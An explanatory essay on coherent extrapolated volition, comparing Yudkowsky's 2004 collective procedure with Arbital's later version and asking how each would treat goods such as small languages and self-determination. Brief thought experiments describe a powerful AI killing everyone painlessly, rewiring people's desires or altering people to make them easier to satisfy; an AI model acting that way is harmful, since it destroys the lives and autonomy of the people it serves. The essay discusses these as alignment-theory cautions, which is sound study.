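# Collective and individual-aggregating versions of extrapolated volition

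## Extrapolated volition and goods of the whole

Extrapolated volition is the proposal that a very powerful artificial intelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, rather than on what they ask for today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on AI safety, gave the idea its best-known form in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004). Yudkowsky would have the AI model people as they grow up together, while some later proposals would have it model each person separately and then combine the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described alternatives in which human wishes are no longer the final standard.

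The choice between these versions matters a good deal if some valuable things, perhaps including languages, belong to a community or civilization and not to any one of its members. An AI powerful enough to reshape the world might give each person most of what they want and still let a language die out. Whether it would depends on details that words like "collective" tend to leave out.

### What Fred wants

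Yudkowsky introduces volition with two closed boxes, A and B, and a diamond in one of them. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it lies in box A, and asks for box A. In fact it lies in box B. A helper who knows this and hands Fred box A has done exactly what he said, and has not helped him. Volition is Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along, although his decision is for box A. (Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with a rival scheme, uses the same word for what a person actually chooses. On his usage Fred's volition is box A.)

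Yudkowsky gives four ways to describe what goes wrong when Fred gets box A. Fred would have been happier opening box B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because of a guess. And he would have named B if he had known one simple fact. These descriptions all agree in the story, but they need not, because a volition can go unfulfilled without anyone feeling the lack. If Fred dies before he opens the box, for example, nobody feels disappointed or looks back, yet it is still true that he would have chosen B if he had known the facts.

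Extrapolation means working out what a person or a group would want under stated improvements. The example of the boxes requires only one added fact, a step so small that we hardly notice it. Yudkowsky then asks Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a well-meaning AI should look like. To answer this much harder question, Fred would need years of learning and would have to take up moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Chance events along the way could produce different Freds who would write different AIs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes are relevant. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

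Most of the difficulty lies between those two cases. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that takes Fred's mind as input and outputs his volition a "dynamic", and he admits that its inner workings are, for now, "something complicated". Calling a procedure volition-extrapolating doesn't make it so, since one could use the same label after replacing Fred with a potted plant and reading messages in the waving of its leaves. The outcome depends on which improvements to the person count. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a reference site that presents Yudkowsky's later version, lists three for a single person: more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and better self-knowledge, with some added self-control. For example, someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and believes he does it out of kindness, might stop if he could see how much of his motive was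 bitterness toward people who wear them.

Yudkowsky shares the worry that this licenses meddling when humans do the extrapolating. He thinks a friend should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's refusal if Fred has heard the argument and still says no, because people guess badly about each other and are too fond of running other people's lives. He relaxes this rule for an AI. In his view, a genie that warns Fred about a deadly wish and then grants it anyway has done something close to murder. This exception is justified only as far as the AI understands Fred, and the essay sets aside how to build such an AI.

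### A procedure in place of a list

Indirect normativity, which Bostrom discusses in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an alternative to the simpler plan of writing down what is good and having the AI pursue it. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying the AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which shares its main title with an earlier paper by Yudkowsky, describes CEV in these terms, as a system for discovering which goals we would want on reflection.

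Yudkowsky's case against lists of principles starts from what they omit. He represents everything a person cares about as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who list ten great principles capture at best a rough version of the first ten terms. The AI then completely disregards U₁₁ through U₂₄₅, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. The figure 245 is only illustrative, and Yudkowsky grants that human minds do not really run on utility functions. The argument depends only on people caring about many things and list-makers forgetting some.

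Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, add a thought experiment about a genie that will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce across the universe forever and with great precision. If told to maximize pleasure, it fills space with copies of the smallest possible mind, each looping through one intensely pleasant experience. A rule to minimize suffering would lead such a machine to kill everyone painlessly. A rule to satisfy human desires might lead it to rewire people to desire only to lie quietly on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm attribute these disasters to the machine's enormous power and literalness, but concede that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail in this way.

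Literalness is the weaker half of this argument. It fits a machine whose values somebody has written out in code better than one that has learned what people mean. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's own restatement of CEV, supposes that designers would first teach an AI to understand instructions as people intend them, and then tell it to carry out CEV. How badly a nearly correct list would turn out is also disputed. *Superintelligence 14*, a discussion post for readers of Bostrom's book, compares the pessimistic view to getting one digit wrong in a phone number, and says it is controversial how far values behave like that.

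Another argument against giving an AI a list of values applies even if the AI understands the list perfectly. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and told it to promote glorious death in battle, it would have understood and obeyed, and their descendants would have had to live with the result. A modern author who writes in liberal democratic values faces the same problem, since he would probably want to change his definition a little after further discussion. So the Greeks should have given their machine a question whose answer could improve on their own opinions. Arbital claims that this approach also has a political advantage, because people who disagree about the answer can agree on how to find it. Two physicists who put the mass of the electron at 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams won't accept each other's number or a compromise, but both can accept experiment as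 the way to find out. The analogy is imperfect, because the electron has one mass and nobody knows whether human values have one answer. Arbital accepts that two people's extrapolated wishes may still conflict.

Philosophers had worked on the underlying idea for decades before anyone applied it to machines. Muehlhauser and Helm place CEV in a family of "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, and cite Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and David Sobel, among others. In a common form of the theory, what is good for a person is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of her, acting as an ideal adviser, would want for her as she actually is. Arbital also names Railton, along with John Harsanyi, and adds the reflective equilibrium of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which a person adjusts principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. The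 adviser theories face well-known objections, some of which also apply to CEV. In their basic form they concern the good of a single life, so they give little help with the step from one person to many. When Muehlhauser and Helm list the open problems of CEV, they single out as "especially vulnerable" a clause that involves many people, the one about their having grown up further together.

### Four places where a scheme can be collective

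Programmers who refer the question back to people still have to make choices. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". At least four choices remain, and each can favor the group or the individual.

An AI can extrapolate people's wishes jointly or separately. In joint extrapolation, it models people while they talk, teach and quarrel, so that each can change what the others come to want. In separate extrapolation, it models each person without the others and combines the results later. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky calls for joint extrapolation, whereas Arbital's summary of CEV includes the improvements in knowledge, thinking and self-knowledge but has no clause about growing up together.

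Somebody also has to pick a combination rule, which turns many people's wishes into one decision, such as a sum, a bargain or a test of agreement. In Arbital's example, two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a kind that both like. If none exists, he should toss a coin to decide whose preference to favor, then bring a kind which that person likes and the other is lukewarm about. A scheme could also avoid the joint decision as far as possible by granting each person's own wish within a private sphere.

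People have wishes about the wider world as well as about their own lives. A woman may want to recover from an illness, and she may also want the forest near her village to stand long after her death. A scheme that counts only wishes about a person's own life would leave out her wish about the forest. Muehlhauser and Helm borrow a distinction between objective satisfaction of a desire, where the desired thing really happens, and subjective satisfaction, where the person believes it has happened. They adopt the objective sense, the only one in which her wish about the forest can come true after her death.

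The remaining choice is whether to use wishes as the standard. In Bostrom's model of moral rightness, the AI does what is morally right, whatever people would wish, so a community's good could count without anyone wanting it. This remains a real alternative even under Arbital's moral theory, which holds that "right" refers to the result of extrapolation. That theory applies to each speaker separately, so the extrapolation of Alice's mind fixes what Alice means by the word. What billions of extrapolated people agree on could be much less than that, or could conflict with it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that a CEV has "no moral authority".

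These choices are largely independent. An AI could model people together and then count only their wishes about their own lives, or model each person alone and count what they want for the whole world. Yet writers often call a scheme "collective" or "individual" without saying which choice they mean. When Yudkowsky contrasts a collective dynamic with an individual one, he is asking whether humanity's extrapolated wishes yield one common decision or each person gets his own. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that the AI should extrapolate "a population volition", which he describes as modelling individual minds together with their social interaction. This concerns how wishes form. In Arbital, "on an individual level" means only looking at one mind at a time. Two critics could therefore both be right if one finds CEV too collective, because a majority may overrule her, and the other finds it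 too individualist, because it starts only from individual minds.

### Goods of the whole

A good of the whole is a feature of a group or civilization whose value is not simply the sum of its benefits to individual members. Clean air does not obviously qualify, because one can account for its value by adding up the benefits to each person who breathes it. The definition does not require a group to have a mind or wishes of its own, and it leaves open whether any such goods exist. Someone who holds that whatever is good must be good for somebody will look for individual benefits behind every supposed example, while the philosopher Charles Taylor has argued that some goods are irreducibly social. Three examples make the question specific enough to apply to each scheme.

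A few thousand people still joke, argue and raise their children in a language that hardly anyone else understands. Each of them needs the others to have a living language. If they stopped speaking it, a complete archive and a perfect translator for each of them would not keep it alive.

A civilization works out how to live by arguing, experimenting and making mistakes. If a powerful outsider gave it the institutions it would otherwise have developed a thousand years later, it would not have decided its own course.

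A civilization could send machines to build a work as fine as any cathedral on a dead planet, where nobody would ever see it. If it is good that the work exists, that is not because anyone experiences it.

People enjoy a language together, and each speaker's benefit depends on others continuing to speak it. A list of individual benefits therefore captures at least part of the language's value, and the dispute is over whether it leaves anything out. The value of self-determination lies in how things come about. Two civilizations might have the same laws, art and level of contentment on a given day, and differ only in their histories. An AI can also destroy this good by being helpful. Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, objected along these lines that even a benevolent AI would be an alien gift, fixing what humanity had not fixed for itself. Yudkowsky, who counts keeping humankind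 "ultimately in charge of its own destiny" among his aims, replied that CEV should give people a breathing space in which to grow up.

No one sees the work on the dead planet. Its planners may take pride in it, but that pride is a separate benefit, because they would feel it just as much if the machines had crashed on landing and they had received a false report of success.

Each example tests a different part of a scheme. The language has few speakers and most of humanity has never heard of it, so the result depends heavily on the combination rule. Self-determination raises the question of how far an AI should act on people's wishes before they have reached those wishes themselves. The unseen work raises the question of whether wishes may be about the world beyond anyone's life. If nobody turns out to want the work even after long reflection, it also raises the question of whether wishes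 are the right standard.

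## Yudkowsky's 2004 procedure: modelling people as they grow up together

The essay behind CEV first circulated as "Collective Volition". Yudkowsky announced it under that title in a June 2004 notice carried by the Foresight Institute (2004), a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) still used the name at the end of 2005, in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.) The title later changed from describing whose wishes go into the procedure to describing a test that those wishes must pass before the AI acts on them.

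Yudkowsky defines humanity's CEV, in what he calls poetic terms, as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and "had grown up farther together". He limits the AI to matters on which the extrapolation converges and people's wishes reinforce each other, and he lets people's extrapolated wishes influence how the extrapolation itself works.

### The four clauses

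In the story of the boxes, Fred needed to know more. Yudkowsky adds a stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. Adding one fact does not settle what this Fred wants, because his wishes on the subject contradict each other.

The clause about thinking faster covers cases where people have the facts they need but haven't thought for long enough. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would see, and prefer, a simple way that uses only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the clause to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons, though people may then find it hard to understand what their cleverer selves conclude.

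Being "more the people we wished we were" concerns motives. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he thinks hatred is never an acceptable reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. It would predict that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings. It would also find that Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he made up his stated reason. With less hatred, Fred would repudiate the plan and be horrified that he had made it. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

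The correction comes from Fred's own wish to be free of hatred, not from a rule against murder that the programmers supplied. If Fred lacked that wish, this clause would not correct him in this way. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people lack any wish to be better, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

A person could go through all of these changes on his own, but growing up farther together involves other people. Yudkowsky rules out extrapolating "the person you'd become if you made your decisions alone in a padded cell". People will predictably keep meeting each other, so an AI that ignored this would extrapolate lives that nobody is going to lead. The AI has to try to model human interaction, however roughly. Yudkowsky grants that social life is probably too complicated to predict in detail, but he thinks the same is true of a single mind, so he asks only for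 what is predictable in either.

He also has a moral reason for the clause. He thinks the extrapolation should include "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where memetic forces are ideas and habits that spread from one person to another. Suppose Fred would never lose his contempt for a neighboring people by learning all the facts alone, but would lose it after twenty years of trading and eating with them. His contempt would then remain if he were extrapolated separately, but not if he and his neighbors were extrapolated together.

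Social life also spreads cruelty, so an accurate prediction of how people would grow up together may not be a kind one. Yudkowsky's extrapolation can exclude social forces judged not worth following, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. The society that the AI models is therefore different from a forecast of how history would go without the AI's intervention. Yudkowsky leaves the selection to the people themselves. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI works out which of his desires he would want it to count, and it includes the effects of social life only "if we want them to be" included.

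This looks circular, because the company people keep shapes what they want, and what they want determines which company counts. Yudkowsky deals with a similar problem about wisdom by starting from people as they are. He asks which definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then asks the resulting Fred again, keeping track of how far he has moved from the original. Asking what Fred would choose if he were wiser would already require a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting definitions could settle into different stable endpoints. The same method might work for social influences, though the essay does not apply it to them.

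### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolated people will sometimes be unpredictable, inconsistent or hard to recognize. Yudkowsky uses a quantity to measure each problem, and expects to replace these quantities with something more elegant once he has worked out more of the theory.

Spread is unpredictability in a person's volition, as when a man has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and the chance depends on something the AI cannot know or compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when he would not want the banana once he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't.

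Distance measures how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as he is now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At a short distance, he would readily agree with the volition once it was explained. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, he would not understand it at all. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his change of heart about Steve is at a medium distance. Yudkowsky suspects that we would call the second distance short as well if people routinely modified their own motives.

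The clauses can raise or lower these quantities. Someone who cannot decide between moving to Detroit and moving to Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were a nicer person, so extrapolating his wish to be better makes him easier to predict. But if he is unsure what kind of person he wants to become, that uncertainty carries over into hundreds or millions of later decisions.

Yudkowsky applies spread to humanity as well as to individuals. Where possible futures depend on decisions that humanity has not yet made, he wants the AI to leave the options open and wait. If spread and muddle grow too large, he wants a newly built AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

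### How much agreement the AI needs

Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions. Those volitions must be neither muddled nor spread on the point at issue, and no strong disagreement may counter them. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they support their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, although muddled disagreement counts for less.

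A majority may therefore fail the test. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong and unmuddled preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but under the simplest one, which weights each person's wish by its strength and adds them up, the 10% would cancel out the 60% if each of them cared six times as much. That figure would be lower if the majority's preference were muddled, and also under Yudkowsky's rule that countering coherence should be easier than creating it. Blocking the majority's preference would not give the 10% the power to have the AI act on their own.

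The agreement required also depends on what the AI would do. Yudkowsky wants the AI's action in the service of coherent wishes, which he calls "influence", to need less agreement when it prevents something than when it brings about something specific. If there are a hundred equally likely futures, ruling out one leaves people ninety-nine, while steering humanity into one takes away the other ninety-nine. He therefore requires less consensus as the range of futures to avoid gets narrower, and more as the range to aim for gets narrower.

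Distance and spread likewise count more heavily against positive action by the AI than against its preventing a mistake. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to urge people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Our future selves need to be much more predictable, and to agree much more, before the AI does something positive based on what they value.

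The distinction is less clear when a loss is already under way. A law that bans a small language looks like one narrow misfortune, which the AI could prevent with a modest consensus. But suppose the language is fading because its speakers' children prefer a bigger one, and it dies out in ninety-five of the hundred futures. Keeping it alive can still be described as preventing a loss, but measured by the range of futures, it means steering humanity into the remaining five, which needs a great deal of agreement. Yudkowsky does not explain how to measure a range of futures or where to set the starting point, and for goods that decay when left alone, the answer could determine how much agreement the AI needs.

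### The rules that Yudkowsky demoted

A few pages later, Yudkowsky takes back the role he had just given these rules. He explains that he wrote the essay while confusing two purposes. One is to design an initial dynamic, the procedure the AI runs first to work out what arrangement humanity would want. The other is to imagine a future people might enjoy living in, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". He therefore declares the essay obsolete two days after writing it, but leaves the earlier passages in to show that he is still working the problem out. The confusion concerns only what the rules are for, and he continues to defend CEV as an initial dynamic through the rest of the essay.

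He suggests some "auxiliary dynamics" for the pleasant future. For example, the AI might set background rules, as intelligible as laws of nature and few enough for anyone to learn, without optimizing every detail of individual lives. He does not want these in the initial dynamic because they are guesses, add complexity, and matter only if people choose to live under such a system. They can also be hard to remove once built in.

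Yudkowsky now adds the rules about coherence and influence to this list, because they would make the initial dynamic too hard to replace. If every large change needs wide agreement and a strong minority can block it, humanity may be stuck with something close to whatever the programmers wrote. He would like to live in a world that required compromise in writing ordinary rules, but not in writing the rules about how to make rules. A requirement to compromise is itself a rule about how to make rules, and people who must compromise on how to remove it will hardly ever succeed. So he now leans toward letting "a sufficiently strong win" rewrite the initial dynamic entirely. The initial dynamic may still include the earlier rules, but only if they do not get in the way of such a rewrite.

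This makes the case of the 60% and the 10% less reassuring than it first appears. It illustrates how a system might treat minorities if people chose to live under it, but the first round, which decides what that system will be, may protect minorities less. Yudkowsky never defines a sufficiently strong win. When he explains coherence, he denies that it is a simple majority vote, but when a correspondent suggests giving more weight to wiser people, he replies that deciding how to judge wisdom would take "a majority vote of extrapolated volitions". The 2004 essay therefore explains in some detail how people's wishes form, but leaves unsettled how to combine them.

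### A population volition made of individual minds

Yudkowsky's phrase "population volition" can sound as though he wanted the AI to consult humanity as a single being. He goes further in a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). A correspondent had described the collective volition as data the AI uses to work out what humans want. Yudkowsky objects that the AI should view its own decision process as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide.

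He had technical reasons for preferring "decide" to "want". Economists often represent a person's wants by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But people also choose between ways of deciding, such as looking for the best option or stopping at one that is good enough, and these choices are hard to describe as pursuing another outcome. An AI whose goal was to satisfy human utility functions might also alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky's approach requires a procedure that takes in many people and produces a decision, but it doesn't require humankind to have a mind of its own.

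The procedure starts with individual people. When a correspondent asks whether the AI would look for trends in the volitions of current and historical humans, Yudkowsky replies that he has in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. Ideally, one would give a person new knowledge, have him sit down and think for a year, and see what his opinion was after fifty years of growing up. Under the clause about growing up together, those fifty years include other people. Yudkowsky defines coherence as agreement between individual volitions.

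The scheme is partly collective, because people form their wishes together and the AI produces one output for everybody. But the wishes still belong to individuals, and the AI never consults a nation, a culture or the species as a separate party with interests of its own. If a language matters beyond the benefits to its speakers, the AI can learn this only from people who come to care about it in that way. Joint extrapolation might produce more such people, because the modelled speakers can explain to the others what they would be losing.

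How much each individual matters to the result is less certain. Yudkowsky thinks the AI might predict a population much more reliably than a single person, as an insurer can forecast next year's accidents without knowing who will have them. In his example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99% confidence that a perfect one would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. Such an estimate might be enough for emergency help even if the AI could predict little about any particular person. The AI could also use cruder models of people, which would ease the worry that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. But Yudkowsky fears that cruder models might introduce systematic biases.

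He further guesses that humanity would want the AI to "satisfice", or accept a good enough solution instead of searching for the best. The AI would choose something acceptable across the whole spread of possibilities for what he calls the statistical aggregate of humankind. He concedes that this solution might not be any individual's best decision, or even what any real group of adults would vote for. He leaves open whether something like individual votes would emerge from a detailed enough model. He would enjoy knowing that his own choices had played a part, but does not think CEV needs this to work.

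Statistics of this kind can serve small groups well on some questions and badly on others. Yudkowsky suspects that most of the fine detail in individual minds will only add to the spread, or will not agree with the rest of humanity enough to matter. That is plausible for a question such as whether to prevent a plague. But the few thousand speakers of a language make up less than one person in a million, and an estimate with a margin of error of two percentage points could miss them altogether. If most other people don't mind either way, what those speakers want could be the only evidence.

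### Why wishes might agree, and what happens if they don't

None of this helps if extrapolated people want incompatible things. Correspondents often ask Yudkowsky how the procedure forces individual volitions to cohere, and he answers that it does not. The AI is meant to find out what humanity wants, and it may find that humanity wants nothing in the required sense. Changing the question until it produces agreement would defeat the purpose of asking it.

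Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect some agreement. Many disputes come from different guesses about facts, which more knowledge would resolve, or from poor solutions to problems that people would solve better if they thought faster. Others come from impulses that would matter less if people were who they wish they were, or from decisions that people would not want the AI to count.

Yudkowsky also argues that wishes arising from mutual hatred cancel out, while those arising from love add up. Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone. He compares love to particles that can crowd into the same state, like the photons in a laser, and hatred to particles that exclude each other.

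The argument works for hatred between rivals, where each side wants to harm the other, but not when many groups despise the same small one, because their wishes reinforce each other. Wishes that come from love can also conflict, since two people may love the same child and want opposite things for her. Yudkowsky's other reasons do not depend on the analogy, but they apply only to disagreements that come from ignorance, poor reasoning or unwanted impulses. Whether people would still disagree without these is an empirical question, which Yudkowsky does not claim to settle in the essay.

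If the wishes do not cohere, Yudkowsky would allow a limited second attempt. The AI could extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree without running into a veto from their more distant selves. If that failed, it could try one alternative order for the steps. It would search only this small space of definitions and stop at the first acceptable answer. A person he calls a Last Judge would check that the answer made sense. If no acceptable answer was found, the procedure should fail, on the ground that humankind does not seem to want anything.

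A wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, quotes Yudkowsky explaining that "coherent" means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition will be coherent. Where several outcomes are possible, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose among them itself. Oddly, the quotation describes running the AI on "an extrapolated human", in the singular, which makes coherence a property of one person's wishes. In the 2004 essay, coherence is agreement between people, and the terms "muddle" and "spread" mostly cover the problems within one person's wishes.

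### The later version on Arbital

Yudkowsky's later account of CEV, on Arbital, opens with a list of three conditions where the 2004 sentence has four.

| The 2004 essay | Arbital's summary |
|---|---|
| Knew more | Knew everything the AI knew |
| Thought faster | Could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Knew ourselves perfectly and had better self-control or ability to change ourselves |
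| Had grown up farther together | No counterpart |

Arbital's later conditions are much more demanding than those in the 2004 essay. In one of the essay's examples, an extra week of thought is enough to improve a plan for reaching a banana. The essay's AI also relies less on a volition the further it is from the person who has it. Arbital's conditions instead require people to know everything a superintelligence knows. By the essay's standards, many of these people's conclusions would be at a medium or long distance from anyone alive, but Arbital includes no discount for distance.

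The two versions treat agreement more similarly. In Arbital's version, the AI acts to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. Nearly everyone might want the AI to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. Strong minority preferences also matter. If a small part of the population strongly opposes cruelty to animals, and most others would gain little from it, the minority should be able to prevent it. Arbital links this result to Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which parties with limited influence can use it on the decisions they care about most.

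In 2004, Yudkowsky treated a complete failure of people's wishes to cohere as one possible finding about humanity. In the later account on Arbital, the more likely explanation is that the designers picked a silly way of construing those wishes and should think again. But they should not do so a dozen times, because the attempt that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

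Neither of Arbital's two pages on extrapolated volition gives a reason for leaving out the clause about growing up together. Yudkowsky may have been summarizing, since the list begins with the word "roughly". The companion page on moral theory gives the same three improvements for a single mind, to which the clause would not apply. Or he may have meant arguments to serve the purpose that growing up together had served in his earlier procedure. In one of Arbital's examples, a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family gives up the idea after a long talk with somebody. He has to hear the argument, but the other person need not change, whereas people who grow up together can both change.

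The dates do not show that one formulation has replaced the other. LessWrong's copy of the Arbital page lists Yudkowsky among its editors and was last updated on 19 August 2023. That year he added a note, signed with his initials, about the parliamentary model. In it he also doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should try to implement CEV, even with a long time to deliberate. The note does not change the three conditions. The separate LessWrong entry that quotes Yudkowsky on the word "coherent" was last edited by someone else in April 2026, and it still gives the 2004 wording, including "grown up farther together".

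Someone working from Arbital's three conditions could model every person alone, compare the results afterwards, and meet each condition in full.

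## The argument for starting from a collective procedure

An AI that can model each person separately could also serve each person separately. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky asks why the AI should not give every individual their own wish, instead of combining everyone's wishes into one decision and risking a tyranny of the majority. Anyone who wanted to follow the majority could still choose to. This question of who decides arises however the AI models people.

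His answer is that individual wishes might be a good arrangement to end with but can't be the one to begin with. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

- The procedure that the AI runs first should not make choices that nobody can undo.
- A collective procedure can decide to become an individual one.
- An individual procedure cannot rewrite the rules that divide people from each other and govern how they interact.
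- So the AI should start with a collective procedure.

He calls this "a one-way hatch", and tells a correspondent that he would recommend starting with individuals if it opened only the other way. So he only has to claim that people can leave a bad collective start more easily than a bad individual one, not that majorities are wise.

### What a contract could change

If the AI gave each person a private sphere of equal size and stopped anyone from entering another person's sphere without consent, people could still merge their spheres, found cities, and sign contracts to obey a majority. They could build almost any collective this way, as long as all its members were willing.

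Individuals could not change the rules that keep them separate. If a billion people decide that neighbors should owe each other help in an emergency, their agreement does not bind a neighbor who refuses to sign. The designers might let people amend the rules, but if an amendment required everyone's consent, one person among billions could block it. A lower threshold would let some people rewrite the rules for others, and the procedure would already be collective in the way that matters to Yudkowsky. His claim that individuals cannot rewrite the rules is therefore true if there is no amendment clause and nearly true if amendments require unanimity.

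The designers could also let a collective amend the ground rules while forbidding it to do certain things to anybody. Yudkowsky objects that the programmers would have to choose the prohibitions, and that nobody could later remove a mistaken one. This objection is weaker than his objection to a fully individual procedure, because a short list of prohibitions leaves much less to get wrong.

### Who gets a wish

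An AI that grants individual wishes needs a rule for who counts as an individual. If the programmers give private spheres only to humans, a human's wishes about his own sphere can't give a chimpanzee one. Yudkowsky would start from the billions of humans alive today and let them decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

Somebody has to choose whose wishes count before an individual procedure can begin, and that choice binds everyone. In that sense even an individual procedure rests on a decision made for the whole. A collective procedure also depends on such a decision, because the programmers must decide whose volitions to extrapolate in the first round. Arbital gives several reasons for choosing all living humans. Including other mammals might build in an error, since their extrapolated wishes could outvote ours and be very strange. Living humans can admit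 others later if, on reflection, they think they should. They are also the people who can support the project or turn against it. That reason doesn't cover young children or uncontacted tribes, but Arbital includes them anyway, partly because ignoring powerless people who are alive seems worse than ignoring the dead.

In an unsigned comment below the entry, a reader disputes that equal weight for everyone alive is an obvious arrangement to agree on. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, and someone old-fashioned might want to count every human who has ever lived. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid a fight over AI, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. Equal weights would take a great deal of influence from almost every researcher, investor and regulator.

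The chimpanzee example supports a membership rule that people can revise, but it gives much less support to letting the first members decide everything else. Even the revision process favors existing members, because those left out cannot vote on their own admission and depend on the members coming to care about them.

### The six-month-old

Infants make the problem harder, because everyone agrees that they count. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human. Yudkowsky points out that this idea belongs to the baby's genes and parents and is not in its own mind. If an AI extrapolated the baby's wishes alone and acted on them, it might produce an immensely capable infant that never acquires a human moral or social life. An individual procedure would take account of things outside the baby, such as its parents' hopes for it, only if the baby's extrapolated wishes called for that.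 Yudkowsky has a similar worry about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might lack the complexity to want what others would call rescue.

A defender of individual wishes could reply that the AI should extrapolate the baby as it grows up among other people, since the resulting adult would presumably be glad to have grown up. Or the AI could make the parents guardians until the child reaches a certain age. Both suggestions are sensible, but somebody has to make these choices for the baby. Yudkowsky imagines that humanity might one day define a range of acceptable starting minds, and require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there. No child could establish that rule by wishing for it, and adults could not establish it by a contract among themselves. For example, the speakers of a small language might all agree to keep using it,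 but whether they may bring up their children in it depends on a rule about children.

Yudkowsky also raises objections to his own position. The civilization of the thirty-second century might think that infants should go their own way, since far stranger minds will exist by then and nobody will be in a position to judge. Some people care so much about individual rights that they would give each infant a private universe whatever the majority thought. If humanity comes to agree with them, he writes, the majority of extrapolated volitions will correct his folly "with no harm done".

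This is right as long as the majority does come to agree. But starting from a collective procedure protects people only from mistakes that the majority can recognize. If infants have a right to their own course and most extrapolated people never recognize it, the procedure will override that right and nobody will correct the error.

### Who holds the option

The premise about irreversible choices has a counterpart in cost-benefit analysis. *Option value an introductory guide* explains that option value is meant to measure the value that delaying an irreversible decision can have. *Option value*, a more technical treatment, adds that the existence of such value doesn't show that one should wait, because acting now may still be worth more. In this case, keeping the option open means that a majority might harm some people before it releases anybody.

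The value of an option also depends on who holds it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out, in discussing space colonization, that leaving a choice to later decision-makers does not prevent the harm if they are indifferent or malicious. A collective that can release its members may likewise not want to, and the people who most need release are those whose wishes the majority does not share.

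Yudkowsky describes such a case, in which only 20% of people are nice, or would become so when extrapolated. Ordinary selfishness would keep the other 80% from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might pass a rule that anyone with computing power can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. The rule would not harm the people voting for it, and only the 20% who care about fairness would object. If the 80% formed one coherent bloc, they might also vote to disenfranchise the 20%, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

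If the 80% exclude the others, the others cannot vote themselves back in. The collective start would then have kept the programmers from making an irreversible choice but let the majority make one in the first round. Yudkowsky does not think such choices are always bad. He guesses that humanity would write a bill of rights into the next procedure and might bind every later procedure to it forever, even if people changed their minds.

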